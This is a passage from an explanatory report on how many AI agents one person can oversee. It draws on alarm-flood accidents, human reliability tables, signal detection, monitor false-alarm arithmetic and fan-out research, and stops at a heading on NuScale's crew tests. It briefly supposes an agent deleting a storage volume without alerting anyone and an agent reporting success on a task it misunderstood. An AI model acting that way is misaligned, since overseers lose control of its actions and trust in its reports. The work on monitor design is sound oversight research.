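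The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks a shutdown, or a switch to circulating the oil without processing it, would probably have let the operators cope with the alarms and find the valve. It recommended detailed procedures and regular training in using stop-work authority, with emphasis on alarm floods. The Board also called this authority a last resort, because it depends on one person contradicting a group during a stressful event.

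The people who have to decide to stop are also the ones who have lost track of what is happening. The Board asked the refinery for guidance on when a situation is becoming too difficult to manage, but did not propose a number. A fixed rule would at least not depend on anyone's judgement under stress. For example, operators might have to put the tower into circulation once their console has spent a total of one hour above 50 alarms in ten minutes. The Toledo console spent four hours above that rate before the fire.

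Stopping has risks of its own, though. The emergency shutdown of the naphtha unit that morning left the crude tower with only one outlet. A company therefore has to work out in advance which parts of a plant can safely stop while the others keep running.

### Longford, 1998

Operators can also get used to ignoring alarms that they have plenty of time to answer. This seems to have happened at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, where an explosion on 25 September 1998 killed two employees and seriously injured eight. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the loss of gas supply affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about $1.3 billion.

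Human Factors 101 quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who wrote a book on the accident, saying that operators there had to deal with "at least three or four hundred" alarms a day. That is two or three every ten minutes, close to the rate EEMUA calls manageable. At 19 seconds each, 400 alarms would take about two hours out of 24, so the operators probably could have looked at their alarms most of the time, but they had learned that most of the alarms did not matter.

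On the morning of the accident, the liquid level in one vessel rose above the range of its gauge at 5:51 am and stayed there for more than five hours. This happened fairly often, so it caused little concern. Very cold liquid probably spilled into the next part of the process. Then the pumps that circulated warm oil stopped, and a heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C.

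Meanwhile, the operators spent an hour and a half trying to restart a nearby unit whose only purpose was to improve efficiency. That unit had a modern computer system, which raised an alarm every few minutes. An older panel with few alarms controlled most of the endangered plant. The alarms therefore drew the operators' attention to the wrong place, even though there weren't many of them.

When the staff tried to send warm oil through the cold heat exchanger, its brittle metal cracked. According to Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), which discusses Hopkins's book, there were no engineers on site who could have recognised the danger. Experts at Exxon, Esso's parent company, had long known that extreme cold makes metal brittle, but the procedures at Longford do not seem to have accounted for this.

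A Royal Commission concluded that the ultimate cause was the failure to give employees the knowledge they needed. Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents Lloyd's insurers, lists several organisational failings, including a poor alarm-management culture, a missing hazard study and incomplete investigation of earlier incidents. The Commission's emphasis seems right, because an operator who had read every alarm that morning would still not have known that the warm oil was dangerous. Better alarm habits might have helped earlier, if someone had treated the high liquid level as a problem before the metal got cold.

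### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The cascade started in the part of Ohio served by FirstEnergy, a utility whose alarm software had stopped working that afternoon. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a technical report by the body that coordinates the reliability of the North American grid, found that the operators received no new alarms after 2:14 pm. They did not begin to suspect the software until more than 90 minutes later.

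During that time, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. The operators' screens showed old information with no warning that it was old. The Register (2004) reports that the operators trusted their screens so much that they discounted phone calls about worsening conditions on their own grid. The callers had working instruments, but the operators saw no alarms and concluded nothing was wrong.

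Should they have noticed the silence? NERC thought so and held them partly responsible. The answer depends on how many alarms they normally got. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* per minute, the chance of receiving none for *t* minutes is

*P* = *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>

If alarms average one every ten minutes, the probability of a 90-minute gap is *e*<sup>−9</sup>, or about 1 in 8,000. An operator who knew this would suspect the software long before the 90 minutes were up. If alarms average one an hour, the probability is 22%, so the same gap would be unremarkable. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than calculated here.

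As a control room gets closer to the goal of very few alarms, a failed alarm system becomes harder to tell from a quiet day. A test signal sent at regular intervals solves the problem, because the operator or another computer can notice when it stops.

The lines touched the trees because FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too close, not because the alarms failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) names this among the main causes of the blackout, along with the company's poor understanding of its own system and weak support from the regional coordinator. No procedure specifically required FirstEnergy to tell its neighbours that it had lost its alarms, and it never did, so they had no reason to watch its lines more closely.

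### How people lost track

An operator usually has to acknowledge each new alarm by pressing a button, which also silences the sound. When alarms arrive every two or three seconds, the operator is too busy pressing the button to read them. An acknowledgement is supposed to show that someone has seen the alarm, but after a few hours the operator may be pressing the button only to stop the noise.

The speed of alarms matters separately from how many are important. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton et al. presented people with alarms every one, four or eight seconds and varied the share they had to detect. The share made no difference to detection, but the speed did. In the last minutes at Milford Haven and the worst minute at Toledo, alarms arrived at rates between the experiment's two fastest. Stanton et al. argue that designers should focus more on defining and presenting alarms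 well than on blocking alarms that have already gone off, partly because operators rarely have to acknowledge alarms as they arrive. That reason may hold on most days, but not during a flood of alarms.

Operators can also stop noticing an alarm that stays on. The high-pressure alarm on Toledo's crude tower was active for about eight hours. At BP's refinery in Texas City in 2005, a high-level alarm stayed on throughout the start-up of a tower that was overfilling. The overfilling led to an explosion that killed 15 people. After the first few minutes, a continuous alarm gives the operator no new information, even if the situation is getting worse.

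The loss of overview is harder to measure, but it probably did more damage at Toledo than the late reply. An alarm list shows a spreading problem as a series of separate ones. When one vessel was too full, an operator sent the naphtha somewhere else, and when the next drum was too full, the workers drained it. Each response made sense for the vessel that had the alarm. But the control room operators didn't know the brothers were releasing liquid onto the ground, and the brothers didn't know the operators had opened the valve. Neither Toledo nor Texas City had a display that compared the flow into the vessels with the flow out.

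Adding people does little about this. A common-cause event is a single event that makes many machines need attention at once, and it can set off hundreds of alarms in a plant because the equipment is connected. The Toledo refinery would have needed 28 console operators to bring its peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes down to about ten per person. Most would have been looking at different symptoms of the same upset, and they would have had to compare what they saw before anyone knew which valve to close.

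## How likely is a person to miss the one alarm that matters?

Accident investigations show that operators miss important alarms, as they did with the flare drum alarm at Milford Haven, but not how often, because nobody investigates the many occasions when an operator responds in time. Estimates of the probability come from reliability handbooks, safety engineering conventions and laboratory experiments.

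### The nuclear handbook's estimates

The best-known figures come from the US nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated how likely an operator is to fail to act on one particular alarm when several sound together. These are the values in their October 1980 draft, which they followed with a final edition in 1983:

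| Alarms sounding together | Estimated chance of failing to act on a given one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.10 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.15 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.20 |
| Over 40 | 0.25 |

Each value is an average over the alarms that compete for the operator's attention. The chance of failing to act on the first alarm the operator turns to is 0.0001. For the second it is 0.001, and from there it doubles with each further alarm, so that for the *i*th alarm

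*P<sub>i</sub>* = 0.001 × 2<sup>*i*−2</sup>, for *i* from 2 to 10

The chance of missing an alarm stays at 0.25 after the tenth. With five alarms, the chances are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. Nobody knows in advance which of the five will be the important one, so the table gives their mean, 0.003. The sum of the chances is the expected number of alarms that get no response, about half an alarm when ten sound together and eight when forty do.

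These numbers rest largely on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann call them speculative and say no data exist for the first one. They chose doubling over a steeper rise because they thought a burst of alarms would make an operator more alert. The ceiling of 0.25 is the error rate they assume for people under high stress. They also allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the true value for ten alarms could be anywhere from 0.005 (one miss in 200) to 0.5 (one in two). The table therefore isn't independent evidence for the industrial limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, especially since it covers alarms that sound at about the same time.

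A "failure" here means the operator does not start to respond in time. A prompt but wrong response counts as a success, and analysts have to estimate that error separately. A group of alarms that experienced operators treat as a single event counts as one alarm, so a hundred alarms from one tripped compressor might count as far fewer.

Swain and Guttmann multiply the probability of missing an alarm by ten when the alarm is unrelated to a plant upset already under way, because the upset takes up the operator's attention. With five alarms, the chance of missing the unrelated one rises from 0.3% to 3%.

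An operator who doesn't respond to an alarm at first probably won't respond later. Once the operator has silenced it, its light stops blinking and looks like the 20 or more others that are usually lit. Swain and Guttmann estimated a 5% chance of noticing the light at each hourly look at the panel, or 19% over four hours. They suggested that the light should start blinking again if nobody has dealt with the problem.

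Adding a second operator cuts the chance of a missed alarm by only about 40% under Swain and Guttmann's assumptions. Colleagues rely on each other and share the same misleading displays, so Swain and Guttmann assume that when one misses an alarm, the other has a 15% chance of missing it too. They also assume that both are watching only half the time. If one operator misses one alarm in 10,000, adding a second lowers the chance of a miss from 0.0001 to about 0.00006. If their errors were independent and both were always watching, they would both miss the same alarm only once in 100 million times.

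In its instructions for using the 1983 edition, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told analysts to double the error probabilities for experienced staff doing simple steps under moderately high stress, and to multiply them by five if the work involved decisions or keeping track of several things at once. Overseeing a fleet of agents during an incident would presumably count as the second kind of work. Better data have been slow to arrive. The NRC has since compared several methods' predictions with the performance of real crews in simulated accidents, but a newer NRC method for power plants still uses error probabilities estimated by a panel of experts.

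### One failure in ten

Engineers who design chemical plants assume the operator is much less reliable. They treat an alarm and the operator's response as one layer of protection, and they usually assume it will fail one time in ten when it is needed, according to *Using alarm annunciators in SIL rated safety systems*, a trade article. At that rate, if a tank would otherwise overflow once in 20 years, an operator with an alarm reduces that to once in 200 years. Even the lowest grade of automatic safety system has to fail less often than one time in ten, so on this assumption a layer that depends on a person doesn't qualify.

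The UK regulator, HSE, also draws the line at a tenfold reduction in risk. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that companies count as protection against major accidents. Such an alarm must help to prevent the accident or limit its effects, and it needs a complete chain: an instrument that measures the process, a device that raises the alarm, a person who responds, and working equipment through which that person can act. If the company claims that the chain reduces the risk by a factor of up to ten, it must provide more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than for an ordinary alarm. If it claims more than ten, HSE treats the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which must meet a stricter standard. The guidance deliberately does not specify what reliability a company should assign to the operator.

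Even a tenfold reduction depends on conditions that many plants don't meet. The alarm has to be independent of whatever went wrong, the operator needs a defined action, and there must be enough time to take it. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, gives examples of each condition failing:

- Before the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, the staff knew that the tank's level measurement was faulty. The high-level alarm was unreliable for the same reason, so it offered little protection against an error in the measurement.
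- In the first Channel Tunnel fire, the operator did have a defined response, but its first step was to check that the alarm was not false. This contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver about the fire.
- Companies often set an alarm so close to the point of automatic shutdown that the operator has almost no chance to act first, and may then wrongly count it as a separate layer of protection. The nuclear industry allows operators at least 30 minutes.

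An agent that is supposed to flag its own risky actions has the same weakness as the Buncefield alarm. If it wrongly classifies a storage volume as holding only test data, it will delete the volume without alerting anyone.

One failure in ten is a thousand times worse than the nuclear handbook's figure for a single alarm. Part of the difference is that the handbook's figure covers only whether the operator starts to respond. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, divide the response into five stages: the operator has to perceive the alarm, keep it in mind as others arrive, diagnose the cause, plan a response and carry it out. If an operator gets each stage right 98% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is

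0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.90

which is one failure in ten. The 98% is only an illustration, but it makes the convention look reasonable for a well-designed alarm on an ordinary day. It looks optimistic for an alarm flood, where the handbook puts the failure to respond alone at 20% or 25%. Hunter and colleagues warn that a site that measures only its overall alarm load may be basing its confidence in operators during a serious upset on "little more than assumption."

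### Picking alarms out of a stream

Laboratory experiments can measure misses directly, though usually with simpler tasks and less experienced people. In an experiment by Stanton et al., the speed at which alarms appeared affected detection, but the share of alarms that people had to pick out made no significant difference. The experiment separated these two factors, which normally change together. If a plant halves its alarms by removing ones that don't matter, the share that matter doubles, but operators also get twice as long for each alarm.

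Forty-five volunteers, none of them control-room staff, watched messages from a real power plant scroll down a screen. They had to click one of four buttons if the newest message was a target and a fifth button if it was not. In spare moments they judged whether two rotated figures were the same, which was meant to represent the rest of an operator's work. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds. Five volunteers worked at each of the nine combinations of target share and message interval.

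People were worse at detection when a message came every second than when one came every four or eight seconds. Detection did not differ significantly between the two slower rates.

Stanton et al. concede that the task was artificial, but they point to a more realistic study by Hollywell and Marshall with roughly the same findings. Its control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute, provided they had nothing else to do. That is five times the rate at which alarms began to queue in the Louisiana experiments. The results are compatible because the Louisiana operators had to deal with each problem, while Hollywell and Marshall's only had to read and sort messages. An overseer could probably sort short alerts into "ignore" and "look into" quite fast, but would still need minutes for each one that deserved a closer look.

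Whether fewer alarms help trained staff is disputed. Stanton et al. cite a 1989 comparison by Sanquist and Fujita in which a new display cut the number of alarms by 80%, but operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. One explanation is that experienced operators use even alarms that require no action to follow how a disturbance is spreading. But the new display also introduced colour coding, so the result can't be attributed to the missing alarms alone. The result also has little bearing on a flood like Toledo's, in which a few alarms repeated hundreds of times, because the twentieth repeat of an alarm adds very little information.

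### Why people miss rare problems

The finding that the share of targets made no difference seems to contradict the common belief that inspectors often miss defects when defects are rare. Swain and Guttmann compare the control-room operator to a production-line inspector who hardly ever sees a bad item, comes to expect good ones, and frequently misses the occasional bad one. They present this as their own judgement and say they don't know how to put a number on it.

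The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Even 2% is one message in 50, and harmful actions by agents may be far rarer. With 15 people at each share of targets, the experiment could easily have overlooked a moderate effect. The measure of detection matters too. Stanton et al. used an index that combines the hit rate *Y*, the share of targets a person catches, with the false-alarm rate *X*, the share of other messages that the person wrongly marks as targets:

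*p*(*A*) = 0.5 + (*Y* − *X*)(1 + *Y* − *X*) / (4*Y*(1 − *X*))

The index measures how well someone can tell targets from other messages, and is much less sensitive to how cautious they are about calling something a target. Someone who catches 90% of targets and wrongly marks 10% of the other messages scores 0.94, and so does someone who catches 80% and wrongly marks 2%, despite missing twice as many targets. If rare targets made the volunteers more reluctant to call anything a target, much of the effect could be missing from this index.

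Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that this index comes from, explains why such reluctance would be natural. Suppose a reviewer gives every action a suspicion score. Harmless actions average 0 and harmful ones average 2, and in both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. If a fraction *p* of the actions is harmful, a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should flag every score above

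*c* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

| Share of actions that are harmful | Best threshold | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 54% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 99% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in all four rows. When harmful actions are rare, even a fairly suspicious-looking action is probably harmless, so letting it pass is usually correct. Real people won't adjust this precisely, but they will also tend to let more suspicious actions pass when harmful ones are rare.

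The calculation treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but missing a database deletion is far worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is a thousand times worse and one action in a thousand is harmful, the best threshold drops back to 1.0. The reviewer then misses 16% of harmful actions and flags about 160 of every 1,000 harmless ones. A company that wants its overseers to catch rare disasters has to accept many false alarms and make sure nobody blames the overseers for them.

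People can also get used to a fault. Swain and Guttmann expect an operator who has missed a wrong reading once to be less likely to notice it on the next look, because the operator has already accepted it as normal. In their model, someone who walks round the plant without a checklist has a 10% chance of spotting a particular fault on the first day and a 5% chance on the second, and the chance keeps falling. Over 30 daily inspections, one person has about a 20% chance of finding the fault. If five people take turns doing those 30 inspections, so that each comes back after five days, the chance that one of them finds it is 92%. These figures are assumptions too, but rotating the people who review agents' records would be an easy precaution.

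### Twenty-one flags for one harmful action

Most overseers of agents won't look for harmful actions unaided. A detector, which may be a simple rule or an AI monitor, will choose what they see. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. For every 1,000 actions, it raises

0.9 × 1 + 0.02 × 999 ≈ 0.9 + 20.0 = 20.9 flags

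Of about 21 flags, roughly one is real. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *h* is the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, *f* the share of harmless ones it flags and *p* the share of all actions that are harmful, then

*P*(harmful | flagged) = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, it will flag about 21 of every 1,000 actions. About 20 of those will be false alarms, so the probability that a flagged action is harmful is 4.3%. An overseer who needs three minutes for each flag will take about an hour to review all 21.

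A detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share of real flags only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise the share to 31% and leave the overseer with about three flags rather than 21.

The safer the agents are, the less likely each flag is to be real. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the same detector would still raise about 20 false flags per 1,000 actions, and only about one flag in 220 would be real. The overseer would have nearly as many flags to read as before, with much less reason to read them carefully.

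### What false alarms teach people

Someone who has checked 20 flags and found nothing has good reason to think the next one is probably false too. Ignoring it saves time and usually does no harm. Stanton et al. cite Hale and Glendon's account that after enough false alarms, a person's first explanation for a new alarm is that it is also false. They also cite work by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on probability matching, the tendency to respond to about the same share of alarms as are usually true. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who matches responds to about 30% of them. Unless that person can tell which ones are true, about 70% of the real problems get no response.

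In *Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms*, Gilson, Mouloua and colleagues (2001) told people that a test alarm was true only 50% or 60% of the time and varied how many other alarms were active near it. Confidence in the test alarm or the rate of response to it ranged from 23% to 97%, depending on the number of nearby alarms. Alarms directly next to the test alarm added about 10% to people's confidence.

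Giving less weight to a lone alarm is often sensible in a plant, because the equipment is connected. A high level in one vessel is more believable if the pressure next to it is also rising. Thirty agents on unrelated tasks give the overseer no such evidence. When one of them does something harmful, its alert will probably arrive alone, and Gilson and colleagues' results suggest that people are least likely to respond to lone alerts.

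Swain and Guttmann thought that frequent false alarms could make an operator at least ten times as likely to miss a single alarm. They had no control-room data on this effect and relied on studies of guard duty. They did have reports that nuclear operators, when interviewed, estimated that 15% to 50% of their alarms were false, and that some control-room staff had wedged coins into the button that silences the horn.

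Trained staff may not respond to doubtful alarms as people do in experiments. An operator can compare an alarm with other instruments, may know which sensor is unreliable, and faces the consequences of ignoring a real problem. Operators also use alarms for more than deciding when to act. In a fertiliser plant that Kragt and Bonten studied in 1983, only 7% of alarms led to any action, and Kortlandt and Kragt concluded in related work that operators used the alarm system mainly to follow what the process was doing. Alarms that led to no action may therefore still have been useful. A false flag on an agent's harmless command is probably less useful, since it gives the overseer little information about the other agents.

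The share of harmful actions that a detector and an overseer catch together is the share the detector flags times the share of those flags the overseer takes seriously. Suppose the overseer takes 80% of the 21 flags seriously. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of harmful actions. The company then makes the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of harmful actions instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The overseer now gets about 101 flags per 1,000 actions. If the share taken seriously drops to 40%, the two catch only 40% of harmful actions. To catch 72% again, the overseer would have to take 73% of the flags seriously, with nearly five times as many to read.

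## How is the number of machines per person calculated?

Research on robots gives a more direct way to estimate an oversight ratio than counting alarms. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed a formula for how many robots one person could keep working at once. It uses only two quantities: how long a robot can work alone, and how much of a person's time it then needs.

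### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the neglect time, *NT*, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time, *IT*, is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up a fraction *IT*/(*IT* + *NT*) of the person's time. The fan-out, *FO*, is the number of robots that would fill all of it:

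*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6. The overseer spends 4 minutes with each of six agents and returns to the first after 24 minutes, just as it finishes its 20 minutes alone. At any moment, five agents are running and the overseer is attending to the sixth.

The formula assumes that all the machines are alike. For a mixed fleet, one can instead add up the fraction of the overseer's time that each machine needs. An agent that needs 4 minutes in every 24 takes 17%, and one that needs 4 in every 8 takes 50%. The formula also assumes that the machines do independent tasks, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) state for their own model, and this assumption is harder to drop. Two coding agents that edit the same file can create a problem that neither would have caused alone. Richard, Frase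 and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate work, the supervisor has more to do and less time to intervene.

### Tests with simulated robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with a maze search. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes to find ten targets, and each person had 18 simulated robots. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of active robots.

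| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

All three types of robot had the same controls, so each robot should have needed about the same amount of attention per interaction. The researchers couldn't observe attention directly, so they calculated it by dividing the time a robot stayed active by the fan-out. The resulting interaction times did not differ significantly between types. This supports the formula, but only indirectly, because the times were calculated from it.

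Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were too long, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and gave it only short trips when they didn't trust it with long ones. A company that times its agents in unattended tests could overestimate its oversight ratio for the same reason.

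A high fan-out can also be a sign of slow machines. When the bouncing robots ran five times as fast, they reached obstacles sooner and fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6. But 1.6 fast robots cover nearly twice as much ground as 4.4 slow ones.

### Why six agents are too many

Olsen and Goodrich divide the interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. Choosing a robot and recalling what it was doing both take longer when there are more robots. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that regaining context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If finding the right agent and recalling its task adds two minutes to the four minutes in the example, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3.

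Software can choose which robot the person attends to next, but the person may spend the effort this saves on understanding the problem, because they don't know why the software picked that robot. If the software picks whichever robot is making the least progress, it may keep sending the person to one with a broken wheel.

Requests for help also bunch together. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which one repairer looks after several machines. An agent still works alone for an average of 20 minutes and then needs an average of 4 minutes of attention, but both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution). An agent that needs help stops until it gets it.

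| Agents assigned | Overseer busy | Average wait for attention | Agents running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

With six agents, only four are running on average, not five, even though the overseer is idle almost a fifth of the time. This is because sometimes no agent needs help and at other times three need it at once. Adding two more agents would get little more work done and would nearly double the wait for help.

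Even this is optimistic, because the model assumes that agents run into problems independently. If a shared service fails and stops all six at once, the last one waits 20 minutes.

### Adding the waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding a waiting time, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

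*WT* covers the time a machine waits because the person is busy with another machine or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

To measure these delays, they had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on bombing missions. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. The average times were 82 seconds for dealing with a drone, 35 seconds of queueing, and 264 seconds in which a drone needed help and the operator didn't realise it. Drones therefore lost far more time to unnoticed problems than to waiting while the operator dealt with other drones.

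In the session with 13 events, including waiting time cut the calculated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the computer helped. The same cuts would reduce the six agents in the example to about four or two. In the formula, this corresponds to a wait of about 3 minutes per request for four agents, or about 16 minutes for two.

The 36% drop occurred with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The operators who struggled most had a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. They spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked drones that needed help now. A person supervising AI agents could easily do the same with a dashboard full of suggestions for improving the agents' plans.

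Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment can't show how waiting time changes with the number of machines. The formula also counts a machine's wait as time the operator has used. This is reasonable for unnoticed problems, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded these only when the operator was not doing another task. But when drones queue, the operator is already working on one of them, so the formula counts that time twice. Queueing was a small part of the delay here, so the double counting probably made little difference.

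### The 70% limit

According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies have found that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. One was an experiment that Cummings and Guerlain published in 2007 on the US Navy's Tomahawk missile. The existing missile was "fire-and-forget," but an upgrade would let people redirect it in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that this required a system of human control where none had existed.

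Cummings and Guerlain had 42 Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and reassign them when new targets appeared. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation. The researchers proposed 70% utilisation as the threshold for predicting such a decline. The number of missiles can't be carried over to AI agents, because the missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional decisions. Utilisation is easier to carry over because it accounts for how often each machine needs attention and for how long.

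In the example, each agent needs 4 minutes in every 24, or 17% of the overseer's time. Four agents take 67% and five take 83%, so the 70% cap reduces the ratio from six to four. In general, the limit is 0.7 × *FO*, which is 4.2 here. The percentages in the queueing table are lower because agents waiting for help can't make new requests, but five agents still exceed 70%.

Queueing theory gives another reason to leave some slack. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into the architecture of agent systems, models the requests that agents send to people as a queue. Unlike in the table, requests keep arriving at the same average rate however many are waiting, as they might if agents carried on working after raising an alert. For one overseer whose utilisation is *u*, the average wait is

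*W* = *IT* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With a handling time of 4 minutes, the wait is 4 minutes at 50% utilisation, about 9 at 70% and 36 at 90%. *SARC* concludes that a company can't decide which actions need a person without also deciding how many people will be available.

The 70% figure is best treated as a planning margin, because this curve has no sharp change at that point and people don't always perform worse there. In the Louisiana experiments, 25 alarms in ten minutes, at 19 seconds each, would have kept an operator busy about 79% of the time, yet a queue began to form only at 30 alarms, though those operators had no other duties. The margin also overlaps with the correction for waiting time, since the idle 30% absorbs bunched requests. Applying both in full would count some of the same loss twice.

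### Fan-out with coding agents

Nobody seems to have tested the formula with language-model agents, but Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) come close in *ParallelPilot*. They first interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents at once, usually three. The developers started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, as the formula would predict when neglect time is long. One who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." Others found that an agent had been waiting unnoticed for an answer, as the drones had.

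Long and colleagues then built a tool that planned which tasks could run in parallel, kept a summary of each agent's work and highlighted agents that needed input. Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel, worked on two small software projects for 20 minutes each, one with the tool and one without.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
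| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Tasks completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |

The improvement fits the theory, because the tool reduced the effort of noticing and recalling. But these figures are peaks, not session averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the robots' fan-out. The projects may also have limited the number of agents. In each, two tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so a developer who wanted to avoid conflicts could run at most four at once. Olsen and Wood had the same problem when their maze was too crowded for more robots to be useful.

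The developers did not have to review the agents' code, and the tool did not significantly improve their sense of control or their success in redirecting agents. The study therefore shows that people with better tools can keep more agents busy, but not that they can supervise more agents well.

### What fan-out leaves out

Fan-out measures how many machines a person keeps working, not how many faults the person catches. In the example, an overseer who approves everything after ten seconds instead of spending four minutes on it has a fan-out of 121. The 70% cap lowers this to 84 agents, but the overseer still isn't really checking any of them.

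Careful supervision lowers the fan-out. An overseer who stops an agent after five minutes because it has misunderstood the task shortens its time alone and probably lengthens the interaction. If the overseer doesn't notice the mistake, the full 20 minutes count as time alone. Olsen and Goodrich recognised a version of this problem: a robot can move quickly towards its target while heading into a dead end. A robot in a dead end eventually stops, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may finish it and report success.

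The software engineer Addy Osmani makes a similar point about his own field in *Your parallel Agent limit*, writing that people can supervise more agents than they can deeply understand. Supervising agents without understanding them does not meet the tests for meaningful supervision set out earlier.

A usable ratio therefore needs to account for how many errors reviewers catch as well as for time. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum review load for each person. When the load exceeds it, the system would slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. They also propose planting known errors among the items for review and recording how many the reviewers catch. A company could find its own limit by adding one agent at a time until the share of planted errors caught begins to fall.

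## What ratios are used for reactors, drones and driverless cars?

Three industries have already had to decide how many largely automatic machines one crew can look after. A US reactor designer has approval for a crew of three to run 12 reactors. Drone companies fly a handful of drones at a time under special permission, and the leading robotaxi company has about 43 cars for each member of its remote staff. These jobs differ widely, so the ratios mean little on their own, and what each machine does when nobody responds matters more.

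### Twelve reactors and three operators

US rules require a licensed operator at the controls for each fueled reactor, and their staffing table covers at most two reactors per control room. The staffing plan of NuScale (2021), an American designer of small reactors, covers up to 12 reactors run from one control room.

| Staffing for 12 reactors | Licensed operators | Reactors per operator |
|---|---|---|
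| Existing rule, at the controls | 12 | 1 |
| NuScale's first proposal (2015) | 6 | 2 |
| Plan the NRC accepted (2021) | 3 | 4 |

One of the three may be elsewhere on the site, so an emergency can begin with two people in charge of 12 reactors. A smaller plant also needs at least three people, so the plan doesn't imply that one person could run four reactors alone.

NuScale started with a task analysis. For each task that operators might face, its engineers considered the knowledge, time and number of people required, the time available and the workload. This led to an initial crew of six: a shift manager, a control room supervisor, a technical adviser and three reactor operators. Two such crews passed simulator tests in 2016. NuScale then tried a crew of three, merging the manager's job with the supervisor's and removing the adviser and one reactor operator.

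Dropping the adviser took the most justification. The NRC introduced the post after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so that every shift had someone with engineering training to assess what was going wrong. NuScale's revised list gave the adviser 27 tasks. The supervisor already had 17 of them, eight belonged to the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications that could wait. This shows that others could do the work, but the post was meant to provide an independent second opinion, so some duplication was intended. The NRC agreed to drop the post largely because these reactors need so little from their operators, and stated that better operator training would not have been enough.

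### How NuScale tested the crew

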